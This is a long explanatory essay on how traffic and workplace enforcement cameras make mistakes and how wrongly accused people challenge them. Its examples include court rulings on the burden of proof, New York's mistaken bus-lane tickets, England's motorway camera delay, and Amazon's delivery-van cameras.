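St. Louis, Missouri, presumed that a car's owner was driving it. Employees of American Traffic Solutions, a contractor that also worked for Baltimore and New York, picked out possible violations from the videos. If a police officer then found probable cause, the city sent the owner a notice for $100. Owners who had not been driving could file an "affidavit of non-responsibility" explaining why they were not responsible or naming the driver. Two owners, Sarah Tupper and Sandra Thurmond, sued. They admitted that their cars had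 run red lights but objected to having to prove that they had not been driving.

Missouri's Supreme Court ruled for them in *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* in August 2015. The vote was six to one, according to KRCU Public Radio's *Missouri Supreme Court strikes down red-light cameras in St. Louis* (2015). The Missouri Department of Transportation's *Automated Enforcement Survey* (2018) includes the full opinion.

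The judges first asked whether civil or criminal law governed the presumption, because civil law generally allows rebuttable presumptions and criminal law restricts them. Missouri treats breaches of city ordinances as civil cases, but the procedure includes prosecutors, pleas and a right to a lawyer, and the city must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a 1973 case about a parking rule that made owners strictly liable, the court had given weight to the small fine and the lack of any effect on the owner's licence, relying on an earlier case that involved a $20 fine. This time, the judges said that a $100 fine is not small for many people and that running a red light adds two points to a licence. They therefore applied the criminal rules.

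St. Louis replied that owners had only a burden of production. The court disagreed because the ordinance let the city drop a case if the owner supplied "satisfactory evidence", so the owner had to convince somebody. This shifted the burden of persuasion on an element of the offence to the owner, which the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1979 is not allowed in criminal cases. The court in the St. Louis case added that a city can avoid the problem by photographing the driver.

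The choice between civil and criminal rules mattered so much because they set different standards of proof. If, hypothetically, owners were driving in 80% of violations, ownership alone would be enough to find against an owner on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard. It would fall far short of the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, since one owner in five would be innocent. The true percentage also changes over time. An opinion in *Unverferth v. City of Florissant*, a 2013 Missouri appeal, suggests that presuming the owner drove may have been reasonable in 1949, when the court upheld the presumption for parking. At that time, the head of a household often held the title to the car and did most of the driving.

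Not all of Missouri's lower courts had seen the problem. In *City of Creve Coeur v. Mary Nottebrok* (2011), an appeal court upheld a car owner's conviction on evidence from a red-light camera. After *Tupper* and a companion ruling on the same day, most programmes ended. The transport department surveyed police forces across the state from December 2017 and received 258 responses. Only Hannibal reported that it still used cameras, and the department explained that the wording of the city's ordinance had kept it outside the rulings. Two drivers thus had a wider effect than most people who win an appeal on the facts, even though they did not deny that their cars had run red lights.

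Under section 172 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, the registered keeper of a car must tell the police who was driving when they suspect the driver of certain offences. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of two men whose cars had set off speed cameras. O'Halloran named himself and was convicted of speeding. Francis refused to answer and received a £750 fine, £250 in costs and three penalty points, according to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a page from a London solicitors' association. Both argued that the duty to name the driver violated their rights to silence and not to incriminate themselves.

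Fifteen of the seventeen judges rejected the complaint. *O’Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* records that they accepted the compulsion was direct, since the keeper faced a fine of up to £1,000 and either penalty points or disqualification. But they also considered its limits. The keeper has to state one simple fact, which is not incriminating in itself, and the police cannot use the section for prolonged questioning. The court adopted an earlier British judgment's description of the penalty for refusing as "moderate and non-custodial". Keepers also commit no offence if they show that they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. The judges' reasoning rested on the idea that people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain responsibilities.

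One dissenting judge thought that the majority had let the public interest decide whether a right applied. That is a fair worry, because almost any useful power can be defended as being in the public interest. Still, a British keeper who truthfully names somebody else has fully met the duty, whereas an owner facing the St. Louis presumption also had to be believed. Austria has imposed a similar duty on keepers, and the European Court of Human Rights put two Austrian complaints on hold until it had decided the British case, as its judgment in *Luckhof and Spanner v. Austria* (2008) explains.

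### Germany's dispute over raw data

German courts have spent years considering what drivers can demand in order to test the device, a question that *Goldsmith* barely touched. Most speed measurements in Germany count as a "standardised measurement procedure". The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, describes this as a technical procedure whose conditions and steps are fixed so that the same circumstances should produce the same result.

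In practice, a court presumes that a reading is accurate if the national metrology institute (PTB) has approved the type of device; the individual device has a valid calibration; a trained officer used it according to the manual; and the authority subtracted a tolerance from the reading to allow for ordinary error. The court then need only state the method, the speed after the deduction and the size of the deduction. It has to examine the reading further only if there are concrete signs of a mistake, so it is not enough for a driver merely to say that the device must have been faulty.

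Drivers need a concrete sign of error before a court will investigate, but the best place to find one may be data that the authority holds but has not put in the case file. In November 2020, in case 2 BvR 1616/18, the constitutional court ruled that the right to a fair trial includes "equality of arms" between the accuser and the accused, so drivers can ask for relevant information outside the file. They may look for errors themselves even when the court sees no reason to. In *Scope of the right of access to the files of the person* (2021), Fromm, a German traffic lawyer, calls the decision extremely significant for drivers.

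The right covers only information that the driver specifies, that relates to the alleged offence in subject and time, and that is recognisably relevant to the defence. The court was worried about delay, abuse and endless speculative searches for evidence. It left the authorities and the ordinary courts to work out the details case by case.

The decision soon helped a driver in Bavaria, whom a court had fined €320 and banned from driving for a month for going 40 km/h over the limit in a built-up area. His lawyer had asked unsuccessfully for the measurement data three times in writing between February and March 2020, again in July, and at the trial in August. In *Anspruch auf Einsichtnahme in Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen* (2021), the BayObLG, the state's highest court for such cases, overturned the conviction and ordered a new trial because refusing these requests had unfairly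 restricted the defence.

The same court refused him the device's readings for all the other vehicles it measured that day, relying on the PTB's view that these have no bearing on whether a particular reading is right. This is hard to reconcile with Baltimore, where errors clustered in particular cameras. A set of absurd readings would not prove that the next one was wrong, but it would give a driver the concrete basis for suspecting the device that German courts ask for.

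Other courts have set different limits on what the authority must release. In 2022 a local court in Bremen, according to a later decision of the Oberlandesgericht Bremen, told the authority to release the manual, the plan of the road signs, the officer's training record and the digital case file with its key, but did not require it to release the raw data. The Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW (2023), the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia, held that drivers must first ask the authority for the material and then seek a court order if it refuses. Otherwise a later constitutional complaint about the refusal will fail. Going through every stage can take years. One driver, measured in September 2016 at 44 km/h over the limit, asked for data that winter, and the Verfassungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg ruled on his complaint in January 2023.

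### Devices that store no raw data

A right to see existing data doesn't help a driver if the device has deleted them. In July 2019, the constitutional court of Saarland, a small state in western Germany (the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes), set aside a speeding conviction because the laser device, a Traffistar S 350, had not kept the raw data that the driver's lawyer requested. As the federal court later summarised the ruling, the right to an effective defence can require a device to store raw data if the driver has no other reliable way to test the reading, storage is technically possible, and the data would help to verify the measurement.

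Almost every other German court that has considered the question disagrees. The Bundesverfassungsgericht lists decisions in which courts in Berlin, Bavaria, Karlsruhe, Düsseldorf, Koblenz and elsewhere applied the standardised procedure whether or not raw data existed. Its own June 2023 decision concerned a Leivtec XV3, which sends out infrared pulses and calculates speed from the changing distance to the car. A driver fined €105 for going 22 km/h over the limit said that older software had stored many of the individual distance readings and that an update had stopped this. He argued that if the state could destroy the evidence, it could decide what drivers were able to challenge.

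The court declined to take the case. It reasoned that equality of arms gives drivers access to information the authority has, whereas this driver wanted the state to have a duty to create or keep evidence for the defence. The court found that he had not adequately explained why the constitution should impose such a duty, but it did not rule that one could never exist. It also pointed to expert disagreement about whether raw data would help, which gives other drivers little encouragement to bring a similar challenge.

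The disagreement starts with the term "raw data", which the driver's lawyer defined as what the sensor produces after necessary filtering and conversion to digital form, before the device selects or changes anything. A paper by the Bundestag's research service gives a similar everyday definition. The Federal Prosecutor General objected that science and engineering have no agreed definition. He also told the court that other checks are at least as good. He faulted the driver for not requesting a photogrammetric report, which works from the photographs much as The Baltimore Sun did. The lawyer replied that such reports are limited in what they can show.

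The later history of the Leivtec XV3 supports her. She told the court that tests after the driver's conviction had found measuring errors in this model. By her account, the errors came to light only after very elaborate testing, even though photographs had been available all along, and experts thought raw data would have revealed them sooner. The court did not test this account, but it said courts had recognised the device's method as standardised "at the time".

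Courts have continued to side with the authorities since 2023. The Verfassungsgericht des Landes Brandenburg (2024) dismissed a complaint in another speeding case over data that a device had not stored. The issue came up again in a group of cases that reached the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW (2025). In one, a lower court had called the Saarland court's demands excessive, and in another, the driver maintained that a reading without raw data should be inadmissible. The prevailing position gives manufacturers and authorities a reason to store less data. An authority whose devices store data may have to hand them over and see convictions overturned if it refuses, as in Bavaria, but one whose devices store nothing does not face that risk.

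### When is it fair to make the driver do the work?

The reason courts give most readily is the volume of cases. The German constitutional court says traffic offences are so numerous that local courts cannot re-examine the technology in every case when nothing suggests a fault. This seems right for the great majority of fines, which nobody disputes, but it is less persuasive when a driver asks for one file about one measurement. The prosecutor warned that checking raw data would overload the courts and that few experts could do it. The driver's lawyer answered that another device, the ESO 3.0, makes its raw data available and has caused no such trouble.

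Courts also accept more shortcuts when little is at stake. The European judges stressed the moderate penalty, and the German court reasoned that a regulatory fine is less serious than criminal punishment. This argument has a limit. In *Tupper*, calling the case civil did not help St. Louis once the fine had reached $100 and came with points. German courts are less strict about the limit. The Bavarian driver faced a month's driving ban under the same simplified rules of proof that apply to a €70 fine, even though such a ban can cost someone who drives for a living far more than the fine.

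The reliability of a device is a better argument when someone independent has tested it. Germany presumes a reading is correct only if a public institute has approved the device, its calibration is current and a trained person used it correctly, and the presumption lapses if there are concrete signs of error. But approving a type of device does little to rule out a fault that develops in one unit, and the Leivtec XV3 was approved when it measured the driver. An employer who wants to presume that a flag from the camera in Maya's van is correct would need at least comparable testing by someone other than the vendor.

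The remaining argument for putting the burden of proof on the accused is that they know more. This holds when the question is who was driving. Owners usually know who had their car and can easily say so, and British law excuses those who could not have found out. But when the dispute is about the device, the same argument puts the burden on the authority, because the driver saw at most a flash, while the authority chose the device, has its service records and can send it for testing.

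## How do wrongly accused drivers get penalties cancelled?

Drivers who cannot test the camera can still ask the authority to cancel the penalty and, if it refuses, take the case to an adjudicator without paying a fee. In London, drivers appealed against only about one penalty in 200 in 2024–25. Authorities have also recently made two mass cancellations, one in New York and one on England's motorways, that included penalties for people who had never complained. In each, one driver's complaint had helped to expose a fault that affected thousands of cases.

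### Appeals in England

English councils enforce rules on parking, bus lanes and banned turns with civil penalties known as penalty charge notices. Thirty more authorities began enforcing moving traffic rules in 2025–26, according to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *TPT publishes Annual Report 2025-26*. The police enforce speed limits, and speeding is a criminal offence, so a driver has to dispute an accusation of speeding in a magistrates' court.

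Camden Council in London halves a penalty if the driver pays within 14 days. Someone with a £100 parking ticket can pay £50 or write to the council first. If she writes within the 14 days and the council turns her down, she gets another 14 days to pay £50, so she doesn't lose the discount by making this informal challenge. If she still hasn't paid by then, the penalty goes back to £100 and the council sends the car's owner a formal notice. The owner normally has 28 days to make formal representations and, if the council rejects them, another 28 days to appeal. London appeals go to the Environment and Traffic Adjudicators at London Tribunals, and those from the rest of England go to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal. Penalties for banned turns and similar offences have no informal stage, so the owner makes formal representations against the penalty notice itself.

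Appealing is free, and adjudicators can order one side to pay the other's costs only in unusual cases, such as when that side has behaved wholly unreasonably. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal handles about 25,000 penalties a year, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). Most appeals take place entirely online, with telephone and video hearings for those who want them, and the tribunal finishes more than three-quarters of appeals within 28 days. The 300 or more authorities whose penalties it reviews fund the tribunal, because the law requires them to provide independent adjudication.

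Either side can lose the case by failing to respond. If the owner ignores the formal notice, the council can add 50% to the penalty, register the debt with the county court and eventually send bailiffs. Owners who never received the papers, or whose challenge went unanswered, can reopen the case by making a formal statement to the court. London Tribunals received 7,847 cases by this route in 2019–20, on top of 36,288 ordinary appeals, according to its chief adjudicator, Caroline Hamilton. If a council takes more than 56 days to answer formal representations against a parking penalty, it is legally deemed to have accepted them. An appeal also succeeds if the council chooses not to contest it.

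The discount puts pressure on innocent drivers as well as guilty ones. As the second 14 days run out, the Camden driver has to choose between paying £50 and risking £100. If p is her chance of getting the penalty cancelled later, refusing the discount will cost her £100 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than £50 only if p is above one half. It therefore makes sense for a driver with a good photograph to carry on, but one who has only her own word may sensibly pay £50 for something she did not do. Bromley Council's *Annual parking services performance report 2024/25* shows that 83% of paid penalties (68,125 of 82,076) were paid at the lower rate. Nobody checked whether those drivers had broken the rule, though most probably had.

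Councils make most of the cancellations. In 2024–25, drivers informally challenged 25,095 penalties in Southend-on-Sea, a city east of London. Southend-on-Sea City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* records that the council cancelled 6,405 of these and rejected 8,300. Drivers may have paid the other 10,000 or so, or those cases may still have been open. The council cancelled another 2,151 penalties after formal representations, although some of those cancellations may only have moved the bill from a hire company to its customer. Only 54 cases reached the tribunal, where the council did not contest 17 and lost 7 more. The tribunal stage therefore accounted for 24 of roughly 8,600 cancellations.

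London's tribunal figures are larger but leave out the same early stages. Drivers lodged 47,935 appeals in 2024–25 and 49.4% succeeded, down from 54.9% a year earlier, according to The London Weekly's *London issues over 9 million parking and traffic fines in 2024–25*. Many appeals succeed because the council does not contest them. In 2019–20, according to Hamilton's figures, adjudicators allowed 16,426 of 32,035 appeals (51%), but councils had not contested 9,624 of those they allowed. Drivers won only about 30% of the cases that councils defended. A council may choose not to contest an appeal because the driver has sent new evidence, or because defending a small penalty is not worth the staff time. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Appeals Data* lists uncontested cases separately from those an adjudicator allowed, so readers can calculate the reversal rate with or without the uncontested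 cases.

### Camera hearings in New York City

New York City's Department of Transportation runs fixed bus-lane cameras above the road, and the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has others behind the windscreens of its buses. For both, the department sends the car's registered owner a notice of liability. The notice includes a photograph, the time and place, and a PIN for watching the video online, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (2024). A New Yorker accused of blocking a bus therefore sees more of the evidence than Maya did when her company suspended her.

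The first fine is $50. Each further violation within 12 months costs $50 more than the last, up to $250. Owners get no discount for paying early but face penalties for paying late. They normally have 30 days to pay or to request a free hearing before an administrative law judge at the city's Department of Finance. An owner who loses has another 30 days to take the case to an appeals panel. The same department receives the revenue from the fixed cameras, so it has a closer interest in the outcome than an English adjudicator does.

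The rules on failing to respond or appear are less balanced than in England. State law treats owners who do not contest a notice in time as having admitted liability. If they still do not pay, the city may clamp or tow the car or block its registration, as the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement* page warns. The city does not have to send anyone to the hearing. A technician's sworn certificate, based on the images, is enough to establish the violation unless the owner disproves it.

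New York City accepts some defences based on facts a camera could easily miss. The city's *MTA bus camera violations* page suggests bringing evidence of a quick passenger pick-up, a sudden breakdown, a medical emergency or an instruction from a police officer. All the defences it suggests for stopping at a bus stop explain why the car was there. An owner can presumably also argue that there was no bus stop at that spot, but the page does not mention this.

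The table compares New York's latest published results, for 2022 and 2023 combined, with London's. For New York, it counts only not-guilty findings, not reduced fines. The number of challenges for fixed cameras is the sum of the separate outcomes, because NYC DOT's chart repeats the number of guilty findings where the total should be.

| | Penalties issued | Challenges to an adjudicator | Reversal rate |
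|---|---|---|---|
| London, all penalties, 2024–25 | 9,462,185 | 47,935 | 49.4% |
| New York, fixed bus-lane cameras, 2022–23 | 1,248,543 | about 102,100 | 19% |
| New York, bus-mounted cameras, 2022–23 | 229,442 | about 31,800 | 41% |

A London appeal comes after the council has already had a chance to cancel the penalty, whereas a New York hearing is the owner's first challenge. The two cities' results therefore don't show that New York's fixed cameras are more accurate than London's enforcement. New York's two kinds of camera are easier to compare, because the same department judges challenges to both. Owners challenged penalties from bus-mounted cameras more often than those from fixed cameras, and won more than twice as often. The bus-mounted cameras may have made more mistakes, or they may have more often caught people who had a good excuse for stopping.

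### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate depends on who appeals as well as on how many penalties are wrong. In a hypothetical example, an authority issues 100,000 penalties, of which 5,000 are wrong. Of the wrongly accused drivers, 10% appeal and 80% of those win. Of the 95,000 who did break the rule, 1% appeal and 10% of those win.

In this example, 500 innocent drivers and 950 guilty ones appeal. The innocent win 400 appeals and the guilty win 95, so 495 of 1,450 appeals succeed, a reversal rate of about 34%. That is nearly seven times the actual error rate of 5%, so using the reversal rate as the error rate greatly exaggerates how often penalties are wrong. Counting only the 495 cancellations out of 100,000 penalties understates the errors, because 4,600 wrong penalties still stand.

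In general, let e be the share of penalties that are wrong, let a and b be the shares of wrongly and rightly accused people who appeal, and let w and v be their chances of winning. The reversal rate is then

[e·a·w + (1 − e)·b·v] / [e·a + (1 − e)·b].

An outsider usually knows the result but none of the five inputs, so changes over time are hard to interpret. Three variations on the example show this. Each changes one invented input and keeps the others the same.

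| | Appeals | Successful | Reversal rate | Wrong penalties still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,450 | 495 | 34% | 4,600 |
| Half as many penalties are wrong | 1,225 | about 298 | 24% | 2,300 |
| Twice as many guilty people appeal | 2,400 | 590 | 25% | 4,600 |
| Half as many innocent people appeal | 1,200 | 295 | 25% | 4,800 |

The reversal rate falls by about ten percentage points in every variation. In the second row, the authority has become much more accurate. In the last row, it is no more accurate, but more innocent people pay the penalty, perhaps because the authority has introduced a discount or made the appeal form harder to find.

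London's fall from 54.9% to 49.4% is open to the same doubt. Councils may have become better at assessing fines and providing evidence for them, as The London Weekly infers, but they may also have contested more appeals, or more people with weak cases may have appealed. Appeals and penalties both grew by about 13.5% that year, so the share of penalties that drivers appealed hardly changed, but this doesn't show how many of the drivers were innocent. Only rechecking a sample of penalties, as Baltimore did, could show that.

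### New York's 3,800 wrong bus tickets

The MTA's bus-mounted cameras, supplied by Hayden AI, use GPS to record where a stopped car is. At the time of NYC DOT's report, the city could issue a violation only if a second bus recorded the same car in the same place at least five minutes later. This protects drivers who stop briefly to let somebody out. It doesn't help when the system has the wrong location for the bus lane, because the second bus will repeat the error.

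In 2024 the system ticketed legally parked vehicles on East 79th Street in Manhattan, on the M79 route, because nobody had programmed the cameras to allow for the legal parking zones that interrupt the bus lane. It also issued fines on the M79 and Bx35 routes during a period when drivers should have received only warnings. About 3,800 vehicles got wrong tickets, more than 870 of them for parking in legal spaces, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, gives rounder figures from the MTA of about 800 for the programming error and 3,000 for the warning period.

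The people in the larger group may well have blocked a bus lane, but they should have received a letter with no fine. Only the smaller group were false positives. Both groups got their money back, but the difference matters when judging the cameras. Hayden AI's chief growth officer told Rose that the problem came from configuration and had nothing to do with the AI. That is probably right about the cause, but configuring the cameras was part of what the company had been hired to do.

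George Han received about a dozen tickets, including three in one day, although he knew he had parked legally. He tried to fight them in court, which by Rose's account was not working very well. Then he went to the local television station WNBC, and after it ran the story he received letters apologising for the tickets. The MTA reversed all 3,800 violations and promised refunds to everyone who had paid. The broadcast may not have caused this, because the agency might already have been looking into the problem.

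Winning several hearings would have done little for other drivers, because each hearing decides only one ticket. As long as the system was wrong about that stretch of kerb, the next two buses to pass could produce another. Han, who kept getting tickets for the same street, also had better evidence of a fault than most drivers. A neighbour with a single ticket might have assumed that she had misread a sign and paid $50.

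A reviewer at the city's transportation department is supposed to watch the video of every alleged violation before a ticket goes out. Yet the photograph on driver Johnatan Cuji's summons appeared to show that he had parked outside the bus lane. The department declined to explain how its reviewers had missed hundreds of cases like his, and it would not tell NBC New York how many people it employs to check the more than 40,000 violations a day from all the city's automated cameras. Watching the video would not have caught the other 3,000 or so mistaken tickets, because reviewers needed a list of dates to know that the route was still in its warning phase.

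The warning period was meant to catch errors of this kind. For the first 60 days of enforcement on a route, the MTA and the city send notices without fines, so that drivers can change their habits and the operator can find what one MTA spokesman called glitches. By October 2026 the cameras were active on 76 routes, some of them still in this phase. The warning period is a weak test, however, because people who receive a wrong warning lose nothing by ignoring it. Few are likely to complain, so the operator will learn about a bad map only if its own staff check a sample of the warnings against the street.

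### The ten-second delay on England's motorways

Many English motorways have variable speed limits. Overhead signs lower the limit when traffic is heavy and raise it again afterwards, and speed cameras must enforce the limit the signs show. A 2019 software upgrade left a delay of around 10 seconds between a sign changing and the cameras updating, GB News' *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* reports. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* gives the example of a driver who sees a 60 mph sign while the camera is still enforcing 40 mph. At 55 mph she would be obeying the sign, but the camera would record her as 15 mph over the limit. Other drivers had too little time to slow down after the limit changed.

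The cameras measured speed correctly, so calibrating them would not have revealed the fault. The transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that the fault was caused by the interaction of two systems (Hansard, 2026). Even thorough tests of a camera on its own would miss a fault like that.

The problem came to light because somebody challenged a speeding accusation on the M5. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the motorways, first heard of an issue in January 2025. It told the Department for Transport about the M5 on 10 September, and by 13 October it had established that the problem was national. Four days later it had its supplier stop sending data from the variable limits to the police. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, the ministerial statement that gives these later dates, Lightwood admits that the government then waited until a fix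 was ready before telling the public, to avoid undermining confidence in enforcement. The October pause stopped new wrongful fines, but people with wrongful points on their licences did not know they had grounds to object until the government announced the problem two months later, in mid-December.

An independent review by Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the transport department, found that National Highways and others had missed ten chances to deal with the problem sooner. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a post by a persistent critic of the company, quotes the review's list of failings, which includes limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, and "voices not heard". The nine months between January and October are hard to excuse because the company held the records that would have settled the matter.

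The company eventually searched about 6 million camera activations since 2021 and found roughly 2,650 that were wrong, from 154 cameras in 22 police force areas. Nobody has published the number of drivers affected, which is lower because the police did not act on every activation. Lightwood correctly stresses that fewer than 0.1% of activations were wrong, but the 6 million include those made while the limit stayed the same. The risk of error must have been far higher for a driver caught within seconds of a sign changing, and a police officer or magistrate dealing with her case needed to know that.

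The low total also helps to explain why the fault lasted so long. There were about 17 errors per camera over nearly five years, or around 120 per police area. Most drivers accused of speeding accept the fixed penalty or take a speed awareness course, which spares them the penalty points. The few who insisted that the sign had shown a higher limit would have sounded as if they were making excuses, and no single court is likely to have heard enough of them to notice a pattern. Outsiders could not easily look for a pattern either. On 16 December 2025, the day after National Highways disclosed the fault, the Information Commissioner's Office upheld the company's refusal to release sign and camera data for one place and time on the A1 (*National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)*, 2025).

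### How the authorities undid the speeding cases

Affected drivers could get their penalties cancelled without appealing. In its guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, the government asked them to wait for the police to contact them. National Highways gave the police data on the incorrect camera activations, and forces began contacting drivers, starting with the most serious cases. The government promised to refund fines, remove points from licences and take steps to correct wrongful prosecutions. Convictions are the hardest to undo because the police cannot cancel them and a court has to reopen each case.

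The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel every case still in progress, whether or not the fault had played any part. The forces dropped more than 36,000 cases, according to GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts*. That is about 14 for every activation known to be wrong, and many of the wrong activations belonged to older cases, so nearly all the drivers whose cases were dropped had probably been speeding. The police accepted this rather than defend evidence from cameras they no longer trusted. Checking every case first would have let fewer guilty drivers off but kept innocent ones waiting.

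Drivers could get their fines back without asking, but they had to prove any further losses. In the Lords, Lord Young asked about people who had taken time off work for a course, or who had lost their licences and then their jobs. Hendy replied that drivers could send National Highways evidence of such costs. Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that penalty points also raise insurance premiums, and that insurers may not tell customers how much of an increase the points caused. Hendy thought that comparing one year's premium with the next would count as evidence if nothing else had changed.

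Repairing the cameras has gone worse than repaying the drivers. Lightwood announced an approved solution in December 2025, but *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that the government was still testing it ten months later. In November 2026 ministers disclosed that the tests had found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, the official certification of the model. National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement. Verra Mobility also screens New York's speed-camera images.

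### Who finds a fault that affects many people?

Drivers supplied the first clue in both cases. They are well placed to do so because they know whether they parked legally or what the sign showed, which the operator has to infer. But a driver usually knows about only one penalty. Han was an exception, and even he could not tell that some 3,800 vehicles had received wrong tickets.

Journalists can connect separate complaints and embarrass an agency into answering, as WNBC did. The Baltimore Sun could go further because the tickets themselves contained the evidence. English reporters had no such evidence, because a speeding photograph does not show what limit the camera had stored ten seconds earlier.

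Auditors can find errors without a complaint, but they tend to report late. In September 2026, Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG), reported that faults in two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of euros in fines (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*). Those two cameras affected about as many cases as 154 cameras did in England, which fits the pattern of errors clustering in particular devices.

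Usually only the operator can measure the full extent of a fault, because it holds the records. It also has the most to lose by looking. National Highways did not search until somebody told it about the problem.

### What makes mass cancellation possible?

Correcting wrongful penalties depends on someone having kept the evidence. National Highways could find its 2,650 errors because it still had records of when signs changed and when cameras fired, and could compare them. If it had deleted either set of records after a month, it would have had to choose between cancelling every penalty since 2019 and cancelling only those that drivers could prove wrong.

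The wrong penalties must also share a recorded feature that distinguishes them from the correct ones. In New York, officials could identify every fine from the warning period by route and date, without watching any video. They could identify most of the other mistaken fines from a list of legal parking zones. Baltimore's radar errors occurred intermittently as trucks passed, so the city could not identify them by date or place.

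Traffic penalties are also easier to refund because each one is linked to a number plate, so the authority already knows where to send the money. The authority pays refunds from public funds. Refunds and dropped cases cost the MTA and the British government revenue but were unlikely to bankrupt either, and British ministers had to answer to Parliament for delays.

Suppose a software update made the cameras in Maya's fleet mistake glasses cases for phones. Her company could find every driver it had suspended since the update only if it had kept the clips and recorded which software version each van was running. It would then have to pay the lost wages itself, and no minister would be questioning it about delays.

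## How do automated systems judge workers, and what mistakes do they make?

Cameras like the one in Maya's van are only one way software judges workers. Other systems compare a selfie with a stored photo, look for signs of fraud, search criminal records, average customers' ratings or count the minutes between tasks. They make the same four kinds of mistake as traffic cameras, plus a fifth that matters mainly at work. There is much less evidence of how often these mistakes happen than there is for traffic cameras. No employer or platform seems to have published anything like Baltimore's audit, in which outsiders rechecked penalties the city had already issued.

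### How common are these systems?

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about 15 uses of software, from assigning shifts to tracking location. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms used software in at least one of these ways. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. These numbers are high partly because a firm counts even if its software only draws up the rota.

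Across the six countries, fewer firms had software for sanctioning poor performance (14%) than for rewarding good performance (23%). The 14% figure probably understates how often software leads to a penalty, because a manager can also discipline someone based on a location record.

Of the managers who used such tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, mentioned by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said the software's logic was impossible to follow. Managers who can't follow the logic are unlikely to give a useful explanation to a worker who asks for one.

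Workers report less monitoring than managers do. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 70,316 people across the European Union. Digital systems monitored the working hours of 37% of workers, and software automatically allocated the working time of 24%. About 7%, like Maya, had software that both tracked their location and directed their work. These workers were mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, and tended to have more stress and less autonomy. Neither survey measured how often the software was wrong.

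### Cameras and sensors in vehicles

Fleet cameras often work alongside telematics, sensors that record a vehicle's position, speed and braking. In 2021 Amazon began fitting its delivery vans with four-lens cameras made by Netradyne. The drivers work for small delivery companies under contract to Amazon. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) uses internal documents to describe how an alert from these cameras can cost people money.

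If a van is 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front, the camera records an "event" and uploads the footage. Amazon adds up these events for all of a delivery company's drivers and divides by the number of trips. Companies with the top weekly rating, "fantastic", typically have no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips. The top rating brings a bonus, which one company owner said was 15 cents a package. In a screenshot posted on Reddit, another owner told drivers they would lose their own bonus over a single event of any kind.

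These limits leave little room for error. For distraction, a company needs fewer than five events per 100 routes to earn the top rating. Someone who drives five days a week completes 20 routes in four weeks, so one false distraction alert per driver in that time would be enough to miss the top rating, even if nobody was ever distracted.

Six drivers and the owner of a delivery company described several kinds of false alert to Vice. Some were measurement errors, such as when the camera read a yield sign as a stop sign. An Amazon driver quoted by Fortune (2023) said a colleague had received a distraction violation for scratching his beard, which the camera had mistaken for a phone call. The colleague disputed the violation. Other alerts lacked context. When a car cuts in front of a van, the gap really is too short, but the van driver did not create it. One driver described an alert for a stop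 sign on a dirt road that had no sign. The system may have misread an image or, if it also used a map, the map may have been wrong.

The driver in Fortune also complained that Amazon counts sipping coffee at the wheel as distraction, although it is legal. If Amazon forbids it, an alert for it would be correct. She disagrees with the rule itself, so better cameras would not resolve her complaint and would only catch violations more reliably.

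Amazon told Vice that accidents had fallen by 48% since it started using the cameras, and that stop-sign and signal violations had fallen by 77%. It added that its staff manually review every event that someone appeals. If the accident figure is right, it is a serious argument for the cameras, though cameras that prevent many crashes could still accuse innocent drivers. The fall in violations is weaker evidence because the count comes from the cameras themselves. Several drivers said they had learned to stop twice at junctions, once at the sign for the camera and again where they could see the traffic. Others covered the lenses with stickers.

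None of this gives the share of alerts that were wrong. Amazon could calculate it from its footage, but did not include it in the figures it gave Vice.

### What tests of fleet cameras measure

The most detailed published test is *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023), which compared three rival dash cams on a closed road in Virginia. One driver deliberately made phone calls, texted, tailgated, drove without a seatbelt and rolled through stop signs, in daylight, at twilight and at night. Motive, which makes one of the cameras, paid for the study. Motive's camera sounded an alert during 95% of the 39 phone calls, compared with 38% for Samsara's and 28% for Lytx's. After dark, the Lytx camera did not respond to any of the calls.

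Those are detection rates, not false positive rates. A device that sounded every alert constantly would have scored 100%. According to Fleet Maintenance, a Lytx vice-president raised this objection, arguing that a camera could catch more events by being "significantly noisier". The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which ran the test, answered that it had seen no false alerts but had not designed the study to measure them. However, a driver who is deliberately misbehaving on a test track gives a camera few chances to raise a false alert.

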